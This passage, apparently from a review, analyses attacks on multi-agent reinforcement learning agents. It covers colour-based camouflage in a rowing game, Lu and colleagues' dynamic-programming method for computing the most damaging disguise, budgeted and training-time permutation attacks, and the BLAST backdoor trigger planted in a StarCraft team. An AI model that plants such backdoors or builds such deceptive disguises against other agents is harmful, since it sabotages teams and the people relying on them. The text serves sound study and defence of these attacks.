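Four simple policies follow from this formula. Let R be the payoff from a race with a paddler, S the payoff from a race with a flailer, k the number of races, and ρ (rho) the chance that a player of the trusted colour paddles. Half of all players paddle. The total payoffs are:

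- **Choosing at random:** k(R + S)/2.
- **Choosing by colour only:** k[ρR + (1 − ρ)S].
- **Leaving after betrayal:** kR − (R − S)(1 − ρ)[1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]/ρ. This agent keeps a partner who paddles and replaces one who flails with another player of the trusted colour.
- **Watching others:** ρR + (1 − ρ)S + (k − 1)R. This agent chooses by colour once, then always finds a paddler.

With R = 3, S = 0 and eight races, they earn:

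| Policy | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Choosing by colour only | 21.6 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Leaving after betrayal | 23.7 | 21.0 | 8.6 |
| Watching others | 23.7 | 22.5 | 21.3 |

The column for ρ = 0.9 resembles a strongly biased training community. An agent that chooses by colour alone earns 21.6 points there, and the difficult skill of watching everybody would add only 2.1. The learner therefore has little incentive to acquire that skill, even though it adds 10.5 points once colour is no longer informative.

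### What a disguise would cost

The column for ρ = 0.1 extends the model to camouflage. It is an illustration, because the DeepMind researchers studied bias, not attacks. In their tests, colour stopped being informative, which corresponds to ρ = 0.5, but they did not make it misleading.

Suppose most flailers take on the trusted colour and most paddlers end up with the other one. Half of all players still paddle, so an agent that picks partners at random earns 12 points, as before. The agent that chooses by colour earns 2.4, a fifth as much, so it would do better without its training.

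Leaving after betrayal helps much less than it did at ρ = 0.5. The agent drops each flailer but looks for a replacement among players of the same colour, most of whom also flail. The formula slightly underestimates the benefit of leaving because it allows the agent to draw the same flailer again, whereas a real agent with a good memory would avoid that player. Watching others protects best, limiting the loss to the first race, and the total falls only from 23.7 to 21.3.

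The trained agents were much closer to the colour-only policy. In the 2025 tests they rowed with their previous partner about a third of the time. With a stickiness of one third and no awareness, the model gives 14.0 points at ρ = 0.5 and 3.2 at ρ = 0.1. Even these figures may make the agents look better than they were, since Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found no sign that the agents deliberately returned to particular individuals. The researchers attribute the repeated pairings to disqualifications, which remove slow players and shrink the choice of partners.

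The watcher's safety also depends on players being unable to change their badges between races. A badge is part of a player's appearance, and a hostile player that could swap it would erase the record of its history. The watcher would then have to fall back on colour.

### A crown for good partners

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues tried to correct the bias by changing what the agent sees. They showed it a crown on every player that had paddled for at least 75 per cent of its rowing in the latest race. They trained agents with four versions of the crown, ranging from one that faded soon after the race to one that stayed until the players chose their next partners.

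By the last race, agents trained with the lasting crown chose partners by behaviour more than by colour at every level of training bias except the highest, and they earned more reward. At the highest level, colour already predicted rowing perfectly during training, so the crown gave the learner no extra information. Crowns that faded early had little effect, probably because the agent still had to remember who had worn one. Adding memory had helped much less than the lasting crown, which suggests that these agents had trouble extracting the relevant information from the picture.

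The crown moves the agent's trust from one visible mark, colour, to another, so it is a better cue only as long as it is harder to fake. The researchers made the crown perfectly reliable by design, and they warn of harm if such a signal is inaccurate or "controlled by a malicious actor". Putting a crown on a flailer would be a camouflage attack on every agent that has learned to look for crowns. The researchers also note that a signal shared by many agents has dangerous influence over them, but gives inspectors a single thing to audit.

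### Colour bias in other games

The 2025 boat race uses the same game and comes from mostly the same researchers, so it is not an independent replication. Experiments with other games give more mixed results on how long a preference for a colour lasts.

In Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, eight red and eight blue deep-learning agents collected resources and earned reward when they met another agent with a similar collection. Colour did not affect reward. Agents spent part of their training only with their own colour, and early on they preferred to approach others of that colour. If they had any contact with the other colour, this preference faded with further training. The preference persisted when a wall let the two groups see each other but not interact, and it was smaller when the researchers made the two colours more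 alike.

These agents could not avoid the other colour for ever, so rewarding encounters eventually corrected their preference. A player in the boat race chooses its partners, so it can miss that correction. Köster and colleagues also attached a penalty to dealing with one member of each colour and marked every agent with a single distinctive pixel. When the penalty was intermediate, agents learned to avoid that member of their own group better than the one in the other group. A hostile player may therefore be harder to identify in an unfamiliar group, because observers have not learned to tell that group's members apart.

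The bots in the boat race never learn, which is its least realistic feature. In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (Gelpí, Tang and colleagues, 2024), both sides learn. Agents gather wood or stone and try to sell it to a "market decider", a neural network that guesses which resource a seller is offering from the seller's 16-digit identity code. A sale succeeds only if the guess is right. When the codes were unrelated to skill, the decider learned about each seller individually, and its guesses matched the sellers' skills 95 per cent of the time.

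The researchers then made three of the 16 digits a group label. Half of the agents in each group shared one skill, and a quarter had the opposite skill. The full code still identified every seller, but the decider learned the label faster than the individuals. With 30 agents, it still judged most of the minority correctly, but with 600 it almost always guessed the group's typical product. Sellers with the less common skill began to offer what the decider expected. The pattern persisted even after Gelpí and colleagues replaced every agent with newcomers whose skills were unrelated to the label, and replaced the decider with an untrained one.

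This result suggests that a group label disguises an attacker better in a large population, because agents there take longer to learn about each individual. A learning population can also make a false label partly true, because it rewards members for behaving as others expect. A committed attacker would not conform, but honest players might, which would strengthen the cue that the attacker exploits.

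Newer agents built on language models do not necessarily share the weakness of the 2021 networks. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models in a text game about sharing points, and repeated the main tests on three Claude models. Once giving points away had a cost, an arbitrary group label typically shifted only about 2 of 10 points towards an agent's own group. Another test paired a member of the agent's own group who had a record of being stingy with an outsider who had a record of being generous. Eleven of the OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured the member of their own group.

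However, after seeing members of a labelled group favour one another, most of these models did favours for strangers with the same label, so a newcomer with a false label could benefit. The models also received each player's record as text, whereas the rowers had to work it out from a moving picture. Agents can also choose badly when they rely on descriptions of individuals. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), language-model agents that chose partners by personality profile followed stereotypes that did not match the human evidence on who performs well.

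## Computing the most damaging disguise against trained agents

In the boat race, colour misled the agents although nobody had chosen it for that purpose. An attacker who knows how its victims react to every appearance can calculate which one will harm them the most. Lu and colleagues worked out how to do this exactly for test-time attacks in very small games, but they did not test any deep network.

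### A ring with three positions

The simplest game takes place on a ring with positions 0, 1 and 2. Two victims choose to move left, move right or stay at each of five time steps. A move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. An agent that tries to stay succeeds 80 per cent of the time and slips to each side 10 per cent of the time.

The reward depends on where a move starts and ends. The agent gets 11.6 points for staying at position 2, 10 for moving from 0 to 1, and 10.6 for moving from 1 to 0. It gets only 3 points for staying at 0, 1 point for staying at 1 or moving between 0 and 2, and none for moving between 1 and 2. (The later manuscript by Lu and colleagues labels the table the other way round, which only swaps the 10 and the 10.6.) A trained agent therefore moves back and forth between 0 and 1, but stays at 2 if it is already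 there.

The attackers' disguise makes the ring look rotated, so that each position looks like one of its neighbours. Suppose a victim at position 2 sees itself at position 1. An agent at 1 should step back to 0, so the victim steps back, but this takes it from 2 to 1, where it gets no reward. With probability 0.2 it slips the other way and gets 1 point. Its expected reward for the move is therefore 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, compared with 9.38 if it had seen the ring correctly.

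The same calculation gives a victim's expected reward on the last move of the game from each position. These values follow from the rewards and probabilities in the conference paper, though Lu and colleagues do not list them.

| True position | No disguise | Looks like the next position (0 as 1, 1 as 2, 2 as 0) | Looks like the previous position (0 as 2, 1 as 0, 2 as 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.20 | 2.80 | 3.50 |
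| 1 | 8.48 | 1.86 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 9.38 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

### Working backwards from the last move

The most damaging disguise is harder to find when several moves remain, because each disguise affects both the next reward and the position from which the victims continue. Lu and colleagues therefore split each time step into two half-steps, first the disguise and then the victims' moves.

They then use *dynamic programming*, a technique that starts at the end of the game and works backwards. Let V be the total reward that all the victims together will still collect if the attackers choose every remaining disguise as well as possible. At the end of the game V is zero. For each earlier time step the method makes two calculations, in the reverse of the order of play:

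after the disguise, before the move: V(σ) = Σ P(σ′ | σ, a*) × [R(σ, σ′) + V(σ′)]

before the disguise: V(s) = the smallest V(σ) that the attackers can bring about from s.

Here s stands for the true positions, and σ combines s with the appearance of the disguised objects. The actions a* are those that the victims take under their policies, given what they observe. σ′ is a situation that may result from those actions, P is its probability, and R is the victims' combined reward for the move. The first line averages over the possible outcomes. The second selects the disguise with the smallest value, which the attackers record. When the calculation reaches the start of the game, they have a plan with a disguise for every situation at every step.

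If a single victim were at position 1 with two moves left, an attacker who looked only at the next reward would make position 1 look like position 2. The victim would try to stay, earn 1.86 on average, and most likely remain at position 1. With the most damaging disguise on the last move, it would earn another 1.79 on average, for a total of 3.65.

The attacker does better by making position 1 look like position 0. The victim earns slightly more at first, 2.12, but it most likely ends up at position 2, where the last disguise leaves it only 0.20. The last move adds 0.72 on average, for a total of 2.84. The attacker can find this plan by working backwards, because it then already knows the values for the last move when it chooses the disguise for the move before.

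To be exact, the method needs a value for every situation. Three victims on the nine-square board can stand in up to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 arrangements, and two attackers that can each appear on any square can present 81 different pictures. That makes about 59,000 combinations for every time step, which is easy for a computer. Ten victims on a ten-by-ten board could stand in 10²⁰ arrangements, even without counting the disguises. Against a system of realistic size, an attacker would have to approximate and could no longer be sure of having found the most damaging disguise.

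### Victims that never become suspicious

The attackers can work out a* only because they know the victims' policies in full. Some of the attackers that Andam and colleagues consider have no access to their victims' observations, actions or network weights. Such an attacker could still disguise an object, but would have to guess which disguise works best.

The attack also requires the victims to keep following their policies however badly things turn out. A victim at position 2 that appears to be at position 1 expects more than 8 points from its next move and receives 0.2 on average. One such result might be bad luck, since moves sometimes go the wrong way. After three or four, an agent that kept track of its rewards would have good reason to doubt its apparent position. The victims in the model keep no such record, so the same kind of trick works on them at every step.

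According to *Model and Method*, a paper on training-time attacks against cooperative teams, attacks on deployed agents may look stronger than they are because the learner does not anticipate an attacker.

### What one shared picture costs the attackers

Lu and colleagues prove a short lemma that limits how much the attackers lose by having to show every victim the same picture.

Write fᵢ(x) for the reward that victim i earns when it observes the false picture x, and xᵢ* for the picture that is worst for victim i. A per-agent attacker shows each victim its own worst picture, which leaves them

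separate total = f₁(x₁*) + f₂(x₂*) + … + fₙ(xₙ*).

A camouflage attacker has to find the single picture x that minimizes the sum f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x). We call this minimum the shared total.

1. The shared total is at least as large as the separate total, because every victim in the separate total already earns the least it can.
2. The camouflage attacker can always choose the worst picture for one particular victim j and show it to everybody. The shared total is the smallest sum available, so it cannot be larger than the sum under that picture.
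3. Subtract the separate total from the sum under that picture. Victim j earns the same in both, so it drops out. What remains is the extra reward that the other victims earn because they see j's worst picture instead of their own. Call this amount Dⱼ.
4. The argument works whichever victim the attacker picks, so the attacker can pick the one with the smallest Dⱼ.

Together these steps give

separate total ≤ shared total ≤ separate total + smallest Dⱼ.

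A small invented example shows the lemma at work. Two agents can see either of two false pictures, A or B:

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 earns | 1 | 4 |
| Agent 2 earns | 5 | 2 |
| Total if both see it | 6 | 6 |

A per-agent attacker shows A to agent 1 and B to agent 2, which leaves them 1 + 2 = 3 points. A camouflage attacker shows both agents the same picture, and either picture leaves them 6 points. If both see A, agent 1's worst picture, agent 2 earns 5 instead of 2, so D₁ is 3. If both see B, agent 2's worst picture, agent 1 earns 4 instead of 1, so D₂ is also 3. By the lemma, the total under a shared picture is at most 3 + 3 = 6, which is the total the camouflage attacker achieves.

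The limit is not always so tight, because a picture that is neither agent's worst can do more damage when shown to both than the lemma guarantees. For example, if we add a picture C under which agent 1 earns 2 and agent 2 earns 3, the lemma still gives a limit of 6, but an attacker who shows C to both agents leaves them with a total of only 5.

### A theorem about a single time step

From the lemma, Lu and colleagues derive a theorem that compares the two attacks in actual play. It assumes that the attackers have no budget limit and that the victims are identical and do not affect each other. Identical victims have the same possible positions, actions, rewards and policy, their moves have the same probabilities of success, and they observe the disguised objects in the same way. Under these conditions, the victims' total reward under camouflage exceeds their total under a per-agent attack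 by at most the smallest sum of the kind described in the lemma.

Since the victims are copies, they can differ only in position. If they all stand on the same square, the same picture is worst for all of them, and the attackers lose nothing by sharing it. A shared picture does less damage than separate ones when victims on different squares would fall for different pictures.

The theorem covers only one time step, and even there it does not show that the gap is small. It assumes that each victim gains only a "small constant" from seeing another victim's worst picture, but the conference paper does not report this constant for any of its games. A single move on the three-by-three board earns between 1 and 10 points, so a victim could in principle gain up to 9 points this way. With three victims, the limit on the gap could then be as high as 18 points for one move, out of a maximum of 30 that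 they can earn together, and the guarantee would be of little use to an attacker.

The same argument would extend to a whole game if each victim's gain covered all the remaining moves instead of one, but gains added up over five moves are less likely to be small. The limit also sums the gains of all victims but one, so it tends to grow with team size.

### Results in three games

Lu and colleagues calculated the victims' total reward over five time steps in each of three games, comparing play without an attack, under the best camouflage, and under the best per-agent attack. The games include the ring, which has two attackers, and the three-by-three board, where the attackers disguise their own positions.

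The remaining game has two victims and one attacker on a board of only four squares, with the same reward scheme as the larger board. Here the researchers averaged the result over all the squares the attacker might actually occupy.

| Game | Reward left under camouflage | Reward left under a per-agent attack | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-position ring | 34.4% | 33.1% | 1.3 |
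| Two-by-two board | 47.3% | 43.6% | 3.7 |
| Three-by-three board | 39.0% | 16.7% | 22.3 |

All three disguises make the victims lose more than half of their normal reward in every game. The difference between the attacks varies much more than the harm from camouflage does.

The values for the last move show why sharing a picture matters so little on the ring. Either false rotation lowers a victim's reward by at least 4.7 points, while the choice between them changes it by at most 0.7. The attackers do worst when one victim is at position 0 and the other at position 2, because each rotation is then the more damaging one for only one victim. With separate pictures, the two victims would earn 2.80 + 0.20 = 3.00 points on the last move. With the best shared picture they earn 3.60, and without an attack they would earn 17.58.

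The level of reward on the ring is harder to explain. Working backwards through all five moves with the rewards and probabilities printed in the conference paper shows that the per-agent attack leaves a victim with 13 to 18 per cent of its normal reward, depending on where it starts, but Lu and colleagues report 33.1 per cent. Their program may have used a setting that the paper does not describe. The narrow gap between the two attacks fits the printed rules well, but neither percentage for the ring is strong evidence on its own.

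The manuscript of the longer article by Lu and colleagues also tests both attacks in a game where two players' joint moves determine what happens next, and reports that camouflage and the per-agent attack do equal harm. However, the rewards printed for the second player do not match the values calculated from them. For example, when both players choose their first action in the first state, the table gives the second player 0, but the calculation uses 1. The reported tie therefore cannot be used as evidence that the two attacks are equally strong.

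### Does camouflage rival per-agent attacks?

Lu and colleagues conclude that camouflage "can rival" the per-agent attack, and say that the victims' reward is smaller under the per-agent attack, "but not significantly". This is fair for the ring and the four-square board, but not for the three-by-three board. There, the victims keep more than twice as much of their reward under camouflage as under the per-agent attack, and camouflage does only about 73 per cent as much harm. "Significantly" cannot refer to statistical noise, because the researchers calculated these expected rewards exactly.

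The three-by-three board is also the largest game and the only one with more than two victims, so it most resembles the systems that people might want to protect. The experiments don't isolate which of its features causes the gap, because the numbers of squares, victims and attackers all change between the two boards. A series of games that varied only the number of victims would show whether camouflage falls further behind as teams grow, which the lemma allows but does not prove.

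Some of the gap may arise because the disguise gives the attackers fewer false pictures to choose from, rather than because the victims share one. On the board, the disguise changes only where the attackers appear to be. As described, the per-agent attack can put each victim into any false state the attackers want, which might include a false reading of the victim's own position. The conference paper does not state whether the attackers used that freedom on the board. If they did, the gap combines the effects of both restrictions.

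The attackers in these calculations choose a new appearance at every time step, based on where all the victims are. Paint can't be changed that often, which weakens the argument that camouflage is more practical because an attacker can simply repaint an object. An electronic display or a radar decoy might change fast enough, but they cost more and can fail. An attacker who must keep one disguise for the whole game can do at most the same harm, and usually less, because the best disguise changes as the victims move. Lu and colleagues do not calculate how much harm a fixed disguise would do to trained agents.

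Camouflage can still be dangerous without matching the per-agent attack. On the three-by-three board, it reduces the team's reward by 61 per cent, which is a serious loss even though the more intrusive per-agent attack could reduce it by 83 per cent.

### Spreading a budget over several disguises

In the games so far, no budget limits which disguises the attackers can use. Lu and colleagues also consider attackers that share a budget of B units in each time step. The budget refills at the next step, and unspent units are lost. Their example is equipment that continually harvests energy and stores it in a battery of limited size.

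Attacker j spends an amount bⱼ on its disguise, and the disguise works with probability

min(bⱼ / C, 1),

where C is the cost of a disguise that is certain to work. (The conference paper prints "max" instead of "min", but only "min" keeps the result from exceeding 1, and the manuscript has it right.) In the board game, C is the distance between the attacker's real square and the square where it wants to appear, plus a small constant. The distance is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. An attacker that spends half of C succeeds half the time.

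At every step the attackers therefore have a second problem to solve, which is how to divide B among themselves:

choose b₁, …, bₘ to minimise Σ P(σ | s, b) × V(σ), with b₁ + … + bₘ ≤ B and no bⱼ below zero.

The backward calculation has already produced the values V(σ), which are the amounts the victims will earn after each possible outcome of the disguises. The smallest sum becomes V(s), and the calculation moves back another half-step. Dividing the budget replaces the free choice of a disguise in the second line of the backward calculation.

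The best way to divide the attackers' budget depends on what the disguises do. Suppose the first attacker needs 2 units for a disguise that always works, and the second needs 3. The victims lose 4 points if the first disguise works and 9 if the second works, whether or not the other does. The first disguise therefore removes 2 points per unit and the second removes 3. With 4 units, the attackers should put 3 into the second disguise and the remaining unit into the first, which then works half the time. The expected loss is 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 11 points.

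Now suppose the victims are harmed only if both disguises work, as when a team will walk into the centre of the board only if both corners look blocked. If the disguises succeed independently, the probability that both work is (b₁/2) × (b₂/3). With 3 units to allocate, the best division is 1.5 each, which gives a probability of 37.5 per cent. Putting all 3 units into the second disguise would guarantee that it works but leave none for the first, so the victims would not be harmed. An attacker therefore cannot rank disguises by harm per unit when the harm from one depends on whether another works.

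Lu and colleagues tested budgets of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 units per step on the three-by-three board. The victims' reward fell as the budget rose to 6 units, at which point the attack did as much harm as one without any limit.

That ceiling follows from the shape of the board. The attacker in the centre is never more than 2 squares away from where it wants to appear, and the attacker in the middle of the bottom row is never more than 3 squares away. The two most expensive disguises together cost a little over 5 units, and the next budget tested was 6. The ceiling would differ on a larger board or with costs that reflect real equipment. The gradual decline in harm below the ceiling is the useful finding, because it means a defender can reduce the harm by making disguises more expensive or less reliable, even without ruling them out.

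Some attackers have a fixed supply for the whole game instead of one that refills. In *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems*, the same four researchers solved this version for per-agent attacks. Because a unit used early is unavailable later, the remaining supply becomes part of the situation σ, and the calculation needs a value for every amount that might be left. Adding the remaining supply to σ would also work for camouflage, but the calculation would take much longer.

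That earlier paper also tests attackers that spend their budgets at random, a comparison the camouflage experiments lack. When budgets refilled at every step, the calculated per-agent attack left the victims 28 per cent of their normal reward, and the random one about 54 per cent. With a fixed total budget, the calculated attack left 51 per cent and the random one about 84 per cent. These figures can't be compared with those for camouflage, because the attacks work differently and use their budgets differently, but they show that planning accounted for a large part of the harm in those games.

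The camouflage results include no random disguise for comparison, so they do not show how much an attacker gains by computing the most damaging one. On the ring, the gain is probably small, since either false rotation ruins the victims' next move. If so, keeping policies secret would not be enough of a defense. Choosing the disguise well should matter more on a board with many possible pictures, most of which might change nothing.

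A limited budget can also reverse which of the two attacks does more damage, because a disguise uses the same amount of budget however many victims see it, whereas the attack in the earlier paper uses budget for each victim it deceives. Suppose each victim earns 10 points normally and 2 when misled, and that disguising an object and falsifying one victim's observations each take 3 units of budget. With 3 units, an attacker facing two victims can reduce their combined score to 4 points by camouflage, but only to 12 by falsifying one victim's observations. With ten victims, the combined scores would be 20 and 92.

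The abstract of the published article by Lu and colleagues mentions a comparison of the two attacks under cost constraints but gives no figures. This comparison matters more to the claim that camouflage rivals the other attack than the results without a budget, because real attackers must spend resources on each change. Its outcome will depend heavily on the costs the model assigns to a disguise and to sensor access.

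## Disguises shown while agents are still learning

A disguise shown during training, unlike one shown at test time, can harm the victims after the attackers have left, because the victims keep the wrong policy they learned.

In the manuscript of their longer article, Lu and colleagues analyse two such attacks. In the *one-time attack*, the attackers disguise one time step of the game. The formulas hold only if the attackers disguise that same step in every training round, so "one-time" refers to the step, not the number of disguises. In the *permutation attack*, they swap the appearances of whole states in the same way at every step.

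The victim learns the same way under both attacks. It acts at random for a very large number of rounds and records the rewards and next states that follow each action. It then works backwards from the end of the game to find the best policy for the world it has recorded. In the test, it follows that policy with no disguises present and learns nothing more.

### What a disguised object seems to be worth

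Suppose that at the disguised step the agent meets either a treasure, which pays 10 points if the agent approaches, or a trap, which costs 10. Both are equally common. Treasures always look like treasures, but the attacker makes 40 per cent of the traps look like treasures too. (The example is an illustration and does not come from the manuscript.)

In 1,000 rounds the agent meets 500 treasures and 500 traps, and 200 of the traps look like treasures. Approaching all 700 apparent treasures would earn 5,000 − 2,000 = 3,000 points, so the agent learns that an apparent treasure is worth 3,000 / 700, or about 4.3 points, on average. Because the agent acts at random, it approaches only some of them, but the share is the same for treasures and disguised traps, so the average does not change.

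The general formula follows from the same count. Let P(x) be the share of rounds in which the true state at the disguised step is x, and let g(y | x) be the probability that x looks like y. Then x lies behind the appearance y in a share P(x) × g(y | x) of all rounds. Dividing by the share of rounds in which the agent sees y at all gives

learned reward for action a at y = Σ P(x) g(y | x) R(x, a) / Σ P(x) g(y | x),

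where both sums run over all true states x. The learned reward is a weighted average of the true rewards behind an appearance.

A wrong estimate does not always lead to a wrong decision. The agent still approaches apparent treasures, because 4.3 points is better than nothing, and still avoids apparent traps, all of which were real. Once the disguise is gone, it behaves like an agent that was never attacked. To reverse its choices, the attacker also has to make treasures look like traps. If each looks like the other 60 per cent of the time, an apparent treasure is worth −2 and an apparent trap +2, so after training, once the disguises are gone, the agent avoids every treasure and walks into every trap.

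### Wrong transitions before and after the disguise

The disguise also changes what the agent learns about the moves before and after the disguised step. Suppose two doors lead to that step, and the agent tries them equally often. There is a treasure behind the left door 90 per cent of the time and behind the right door 10 per cent of the time, and a trap otherwise. If 40 per cent of traps look like treasures, the agent records an apparent treasure in 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 94 per cent of its tries at the left door and 10 + 0.4 × 90 = 46 per cent of its tries at the right.

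The agent also averages the transitions that follow the disguised step, using the same weights as for the learned reward. If treasures always lead to an exit and traps never do, the agent learns that an apparent treasure leads to the exit 71 per cent of the time (500 / 700).

These errors can damage an earlier decision even when the agent still chooses correctly at the disguised step. Leaving the exit aside, the left door is actually worth 9 points and the right door 1 point, because the agent collects treasures and avoids traps. The misled agent values the doors at 0.94 × 4.3 = 4.0 and 0.46 × 4.3 = 2.0. If reaching the left door loses the agent 3 points, an honestly trained agent still chooses it and earns 6 points. The misled agent expects a net gain of only 1 point from the left door, so it chooses the right door and earns 1 point. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*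 (2026) describes the same danger for agents that plan with a learned model, where small errors about transitions can spread over the whole planning horizon.

The learner in the manuscript is also easier to deceive than it needs to be. It assigns an apparent treasure the same value behind either door, although apparent treasures are worth an average of 9.1 points behind the left door and −5.7 behind the right. An agent that remembered which door it had used could learn both values, and would ignore apparent treasures behind the right door for as long as the disguise lasted.

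### Swapping the appearances of states

In the permutation attack, each true state always has the same false appearance, and no two states share one, so the agent can still tell the states apart.

| True room | Stay | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 points | 0 points, and the agent moves to the blue room |
| Blue | 1 point | 0 points, and the agent moves to the red room |

With two moves left, the red room is worth 20 points because the agent stays twice. The blue room is worth 10 because the agent's best plan is to move to the red room and then stay there.

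During training, the attacker makes the red room look blue and the blue room look red. Staying earns the agent 10 points in the room that looks blue and 1 point in the one that looks red. The agent therefore learns to value the blue-looking room at 20 and the red-looking room at 10, which are the correct values with the colors swapped.

Lu and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of states. Write M for the matrix that exchanges the labels. The agent observes the rewards MR instead of R and the transitions MPMᵀ instead of P. Suppose its current estimates are the true estimates relabelled, MV. Its next estimates are then

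max over actions of [ MR + γ MPMᵀMV ] = M × max over actions of [ R + γPV ],

where γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The two sides are equal because MᵀM cancels out: exchanging the labels and exchanging them back changes nothing. If the estimates start at zero, they are relabelled versions of the true ones after every update, and so are the final values.

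The resulting policy suits the disguised world perfectly, so everything depends on whether the disguise stays in place.

| Starting room, two moves left | Honest training and test | Swap in training only | Swap in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Blue | 10 | 2 | 10 |

If the attacker removes the disguise, an agent in the red room mistakes it for the poor room, leaves, and ends with 1 point. If the disguise stays, the agent earns as much as it would have without interference. The attacker therefore has to remove the disguise at the right moment. A sudden fall in reward after deployment could mean that a disguise has disappeared.

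### Hiding which disguise is in use

Another weakness of a fixed swap is that it destroys no information, so a victim that learned of it could relabel its policy and play normally. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) therefore randomizes what the victim sees during training.

In their example, an opponent sends probing drones to find out whether a country has strong air defences. The country tosses a coin. On heads it shows defences throughout the probing, borrowing them if it has none, and on tails it shows nothing. Even if the opponent knows about the coin, it learns nothing about the real defences.

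The researchers calculated the effect in a game with three positions and two equally likely sets of movement rules. From the worst starting position, a victim that knew the attacker's strategy and planned for the uncertainty still lost about 44 per cent of the value available to an agent that knew the true rules.

However, "invincible" describes only what the victim can infer from the movements it sees. In another test, the attacker randomly permutes three states but leaves the rewards unchanged. Every combination of state and action has a different reward, so a victim that knew which reward belonged to each combination could identify its true state from a single reward.

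### A bound on beliefs

Lu and colleagues also prove a bound for the permutation attack. It concerns the largest difference, over all states, between a state's true value V* and the value the victim has learned for it after n rounds of calculation. As n grows, that difference approaches

the largest difference between V* and MV*,

which is the greatest difference in true value between a state and the one whose appearance it has exchanged with it (or, in a longer cycle of swaps, passed on to it). The remaining error is at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the first round.

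The theorem concerns the victim's beliefs, which can be a poor guide to the reward it earns. Suppose a red room and a blue room each have two levers. The left lever gives 10 points in the red room, the right lever gives 10 in the blue room, and the others give nothing. Both rooms have the same value, so the bound is zero. Yet an agent trained under the swap pulls the wrong lever in both rooms once the disguise is gone, and earns nothing.

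A large error in the agent's beliefs can also be harmless. With one move left in the earlier two-room game, the rooms are worth 10 and 1, so the agent's beliefs are off by 9 points. It loses nothing, because it stays in whichever room it is in.

Two other theorems in the manuscript do concern test reward. They apply the lemma on shared appearance to training-time attacks, and put an upper limit on how much more the victims can earn after all training under one disguise than after each training under a separate one. For identical agents with the same starting positions, the difference is zero because the same training disguise is worst for all of them, even if they later move to different squares. The theorems do not establish how much reward the victims lose under either attack.

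### One disguised step out of seven

The manuscript tests only the one-time attack. Two agents move around a circle of three positions for seven steps, and the attacker disguises step 3. The agents have different rewards. At position 2, for example, one earns about 40 points for staying, and the other earns about 40 for moving left.

Under the disguise, an agent never sees its real position. In Lu and colleagues' example, each position looks like one of its neighbours 69 per cent of the time and like the other the rest of the time. When the first agent appears to be at position 2, it is really at 0 or 1, where staying earns 1 or 10 points. By the formula above, it learns that staying at position 2 at step 3 is worth about 4 points instead of 40.

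When both agents started at position 0, their total expected reward in the undisguised test was about 28.5 per cent lower than under honest training. Lu and colleagues report a similar result for a single agent. They drew the disguise's probabilities at random instead of searching for the most harmful ones, so a better-chosen disguise might do more damage.

The 28.5 per cent loss is surprisingly large. Lu and colleagues attribute it to wrong actions at step 3, but with the rewards and probabilities in the manuscript, even the worst actions at that step would reduce the agents' seven-step total by only about 20 per cent if they chose well at every other step. The program may have used settings that the manuscript omits. It is credible that a single disguised step can cause lasting harm, but the exact figure needs an independent check.

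The experiment is also a weak test of camouflage in particular, because the calculation draws each agent's false position separately, using the same probabilities. With the printed numbers, the two agents would see the circle rotated in different directions 43 per cent of the time. If the circle itself were disguised, both agents would see it rotated the same way. The similar result for one agent is consistent with this, since nothing in the set-up makes the agents' errors depend on each other.

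### What a deep learner might do differently

The victims in this experiment are exact planners with unlimited experience. A neural network that learns from limited data while it plays could suffer either more or less harm.

A learner that behaves randomly meets each true state at a fixed rate, so the weights P(x) in the formula are also fixed. Most real learners change their behaviour as they improve, and the weights can change as a result. In the example with the doors, an agent that came to prefer the left door would meet mostly real treasures. Its estimate for an apparent treasure would then rise from 4.3 towards 9.1, so the agent would repair part of the damage by itself.

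Limited data can have the opposite effect. After five approaches to apparent treasures, there is a 14 per cent chance that most were traps and the average reward was negative. A learner that then avoids apparent treasures may never correct the error, like the coin collector that avoids decoys.

The exact planner also keeps separate records for each time step. Many networks are not given the time step, so they combine the disguised step with all the others. If the treasure game had seven such steps and the attacker disguised one, the estimate for an apparent treasure would be 33 / 3.7 = 8.9 points at every step, so the error would be smaller than the exact planner's but would affect all seven steps.

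This group's closest deep-network test is in the paper on random disguises. Lu, Lai and Xu trained a deep Q-learner to balance a pole on a cart while adding a constant error to its four sensor readings in half the cases. This attack targets one agent's sensors, so the test gives little evidence about how a network learns from a disguised object.

### Triggers planted during training

Experiments with deep networks have focused on a related attack, the *backdoor*, in which the attacker trains a policy to respond harmfully to a particular sight or event, the *trigger*. The backdoored policy works until the trigger appears, whereas a permutation attack produces a policy that fails when the disguise disappears.

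In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in one member of a cooperative team. The team fought simulated battles from the video game *StarCraft*, in which every unit on one side is a separate learning agent. The trigger is the movement of an enemy unit that otherwise looks like any other. The unit moves back and forth near the backdoored agent, at set distances, over five time steps.

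The attacker starts with a trained team, retrains one agent and leaves the others unchanged. On the map with eight agents, the trigger appears in 5 per cent of the training episodes. For 20 time steps after it appears, the attacker replaces the agent's normal reward with one that is higher if its teammates end up in situations like the worst moments of earlier games, and if its behaviour changes what they do next.

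Fang and colleagues tested three standard methods for training cooperative teams and report these win rates on that map:

| Training method | Original team | Backdoored team, no trigger | Backdoored team, trigger shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |
| QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |

The results on two smaller maps were similar. After the trigger, the backdoored agent left the fight but stayed in view, and some teammates followed it into bad positions. The others then faced the enemy with fewer units and lost.

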